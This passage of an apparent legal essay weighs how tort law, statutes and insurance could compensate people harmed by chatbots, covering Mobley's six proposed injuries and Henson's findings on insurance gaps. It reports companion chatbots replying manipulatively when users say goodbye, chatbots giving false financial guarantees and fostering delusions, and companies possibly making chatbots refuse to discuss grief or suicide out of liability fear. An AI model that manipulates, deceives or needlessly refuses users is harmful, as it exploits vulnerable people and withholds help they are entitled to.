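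If a statute banned particular practices and set a fixed sum in damages, courts would also avoid having to put a price on lost time. But the total would need a limit. Suppose that a user says goodnight to a companion chatbot every day for a year and receives a manipulative reply 37.4% of the time, the average in five of the apps that De Freitas and colleagues tested. Under one reading of California's SB 243, the company would owe $1,000 for each of about 137 replies, or $137,000 to somebody who paid $240 for the subscription. A single payment of a few hundred dollars and an order to stop would be much easier to defend.

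### New names for injuries

Mobley (2026), in *The Six Harms Doctrine*, lists six injuries that courts could recognise when people interact with AI that simulates emotion:

- Empathic misallocation: using up one's resources to care for something that cannot care back
- Attachment damage: a reduced capacity for relationships with people
- Infrastructure collapse: a progressive psychological decline
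- Vulnerable context exploitation: greater harm to people who are already vulnerable
- Crisis outcome: self-harm, suicide or a psychiatric crisis
- Neurological infrastructure damage: measurable changes to the brain caused by a chatbot's words

The list describes the companion user's losses better than any existing tort. Mobley also argues that people can become attached to a chatbot while knowing that it is a machine. If so, a company should not be able to claim that users accepted the risk just because it told them they were talking to a machine.

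However, several of the categories would cover too much or add little. People spend money and affection on fictional characters and football teams that will never love them back, so empathic misallocation would need a further condition, such as a design that exploits loneliness. Vulnerability makes other injuries worse but is not itself an injury. Learning a language changes the brain, so a scan that shows a change does not prove damage. Self-harm and suicide are already actionable damage.

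Mobley wants claimants to prove these injuries with validated clinical tests. That would exclude people who are merely annoyed, but it would also come close to restoring the requirement of a diagnosis. The list would not help the investor or the voter.

The table shows how each user would fare, assuming that they can prove causation and any fault that the proposal requires.

| User | Ramakrishnan's duty | AI LEAD Act | Ban on particular manipulative practices | Mobley's list |
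|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investor, told of a false guarantee | Yes, if the model behaved like a liar | Yes | Only if the ban covers it | No |
| Investor, told only the truth | No | Possibly | Possibly, for pressure | No |
| Companion user | No | Possibly | Yes, for manipulative goodbyes | Yes |
| Deluded user without an illness | Probably not | Yes | Unlikely | Possibly |
| Voter | No | Doubtful | Unlikely | No |

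### The case for leaving the gaps

Companies bear the cost of liability, but most of the benefit of a good answer goes to the user. Suppose a chatbot's financial advice saves a million users $100 each and costs a thousand users $30,000 each. Users as a group are $70 million better off. If the company earns $10 million from these conversations and must pay for all $30 million in losses, it will stop discussing money. People who can afford a financial adviser will hardly notice, but many others will have nobody to ask.

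This argument is much stronger against strict liability than against negligence. A company that pays only when it has been careless can test its service properly and keep offering it. But trials are expensive and juries make mistakes, so even a careful company might decide that some subjects are not worth the risk. If distress alone were enough for a claim, a company might make its chatbot refuse to discuss grief, suicide or a failing marriage, even with people it would have helped. Ayres and Balkin are right that fear of liability does not deter a program from speaking, but it can lead the company to restrict what the program discusses.

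An open-ended duty to prevent distress or changed beliefs could also create indeterminate liability, giving millions of people claims for losses that nobody can measure well.

Fairness between victims is another reason for restraint. If a canvasser and a chatbot tell two neighbours the same false story about the mayor, it seems arbitrary to compensate only the neighbour who spoke to the chatbot. But the same principle supports Ramakrishnan's proposal, because the victim of a human fraudster can already sue.

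The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's confidence in existing English law somewhat supports the case against a special regime. According to SCL, the taskforce reasons that the common law is flexible and has adapted to earlier technologies. But a judge could apply the existing rules without difficulty and still find that the companion user is not entitled to compensation.

Regulators have an advantage when the harm is spread thinly over many people, because they can examine thousands of conversations and order a change before the next election. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes talks in September about letting the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft bill would also let officials block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe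 models* (2026). These powers would not repay the investor. The draft would also override state AI laws, so depending on its wording, it might remove claims that users have now.

Ramakrishnan himself gives one of the best arguments against relying on liability: it discourages developers from looking for harm. OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of psychosis or mania is useful to doctors, but also to anyone trying to prove that the company could foresee the danger, so a cautious lawyer might advise the next company not to make one. This matters more for AI than for most products because the developers have much of the expertise and nearly all of the data.

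Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could make a developer pay extra damages if it harms someone and has not taken reasonable measures to discover and disclose the incident, or has not employed independent investigators. This would make ignorance more expensive, but he doubts it would fully solve the problem. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI for the time being. He now thinks governments urgently need to require developers to investigate risks and have independent parties check their work, because dangerous capabilities are emerging.

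Together, these objections justify leaving public bodies to deal with the voter's changed belief. They are much weaker against a duty to prevent conduct that resembles fraud, where the loss is measurable and a human wrongdoer would have to pay. The companion user's case falls in between, because banning a few well-defined tricks would threaten little useful conversation, but a general right to sue over dependency would threaten a lot of it.

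### Whether anyone would pay

A successful claimant also needs a defendant with money or insurance. Google could easily pay the investor $30,000, but a large verdict might bankrupt a small company with one companion app.

Henson, in *Artificial Intelligence, Judicial Evolution, and Insurance* (2026), finds that the usual American business insurance policies do not cover much of the harm chatbots cause. General liability insurance covers "bodily injury", which most courts interpret as excluding purely emotional harm. Henson thinks it may not cover even injuries from self-harm, because they began with mental harm. Policies for professional mistakes usually exclude bodily injury and generally do not cover purely emotional harm. Cyber insurance mainly covers data breaches and attacks. The deluded user's claim could therefore fall outside every policy the company has bought.

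The way claimants describe their case can make insurers less likely to pay. General liability policies cover accidents, so when lawyers allege that a company deliberately designed its product to be addictive, as they often do, they may impress a jury but also give the insurer a reason to refuse. A claim based on carelessness, such as one under Ramakrishnan's duty, should be easier to insure, because coverage depends on what the company intended and not on how the model behaved.

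Some insurers have started to exclude AI explicitly. Henson quotes one exclusion that covers any alleged breach of duty in creating, using or developing AI. Others sell special AI policies, but these mostly cover economic losses from technical failures such as false answers or declining performance. The investor's claim is therefore easier to insure than the deluded user's, and one insurer told Henson that its policy would probably not cover the injuries she describes.

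Henson wants insurers to sell policies that expressly cover emotional harm, including self-harm that follows from it. Insurers have been wary because such harm is hard to verify and to limit. She expects judges may be more willing to expand liability once they know insurance is available. But insurers would find it easier to price these policies if judges had already decided which claims can succeed, so insurers and judges may each wait for the other to act.

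The AI LEAD Act would partly address insolvency by letting claimants recover from the deployer if the developer cannot pay. This would help someone who became ill after using a therapy chatbot that a clinic had licensed from a bankrupt startup. But the clinic may have had no part in designing the chatbot, and its own insurance could have the same exclusions.
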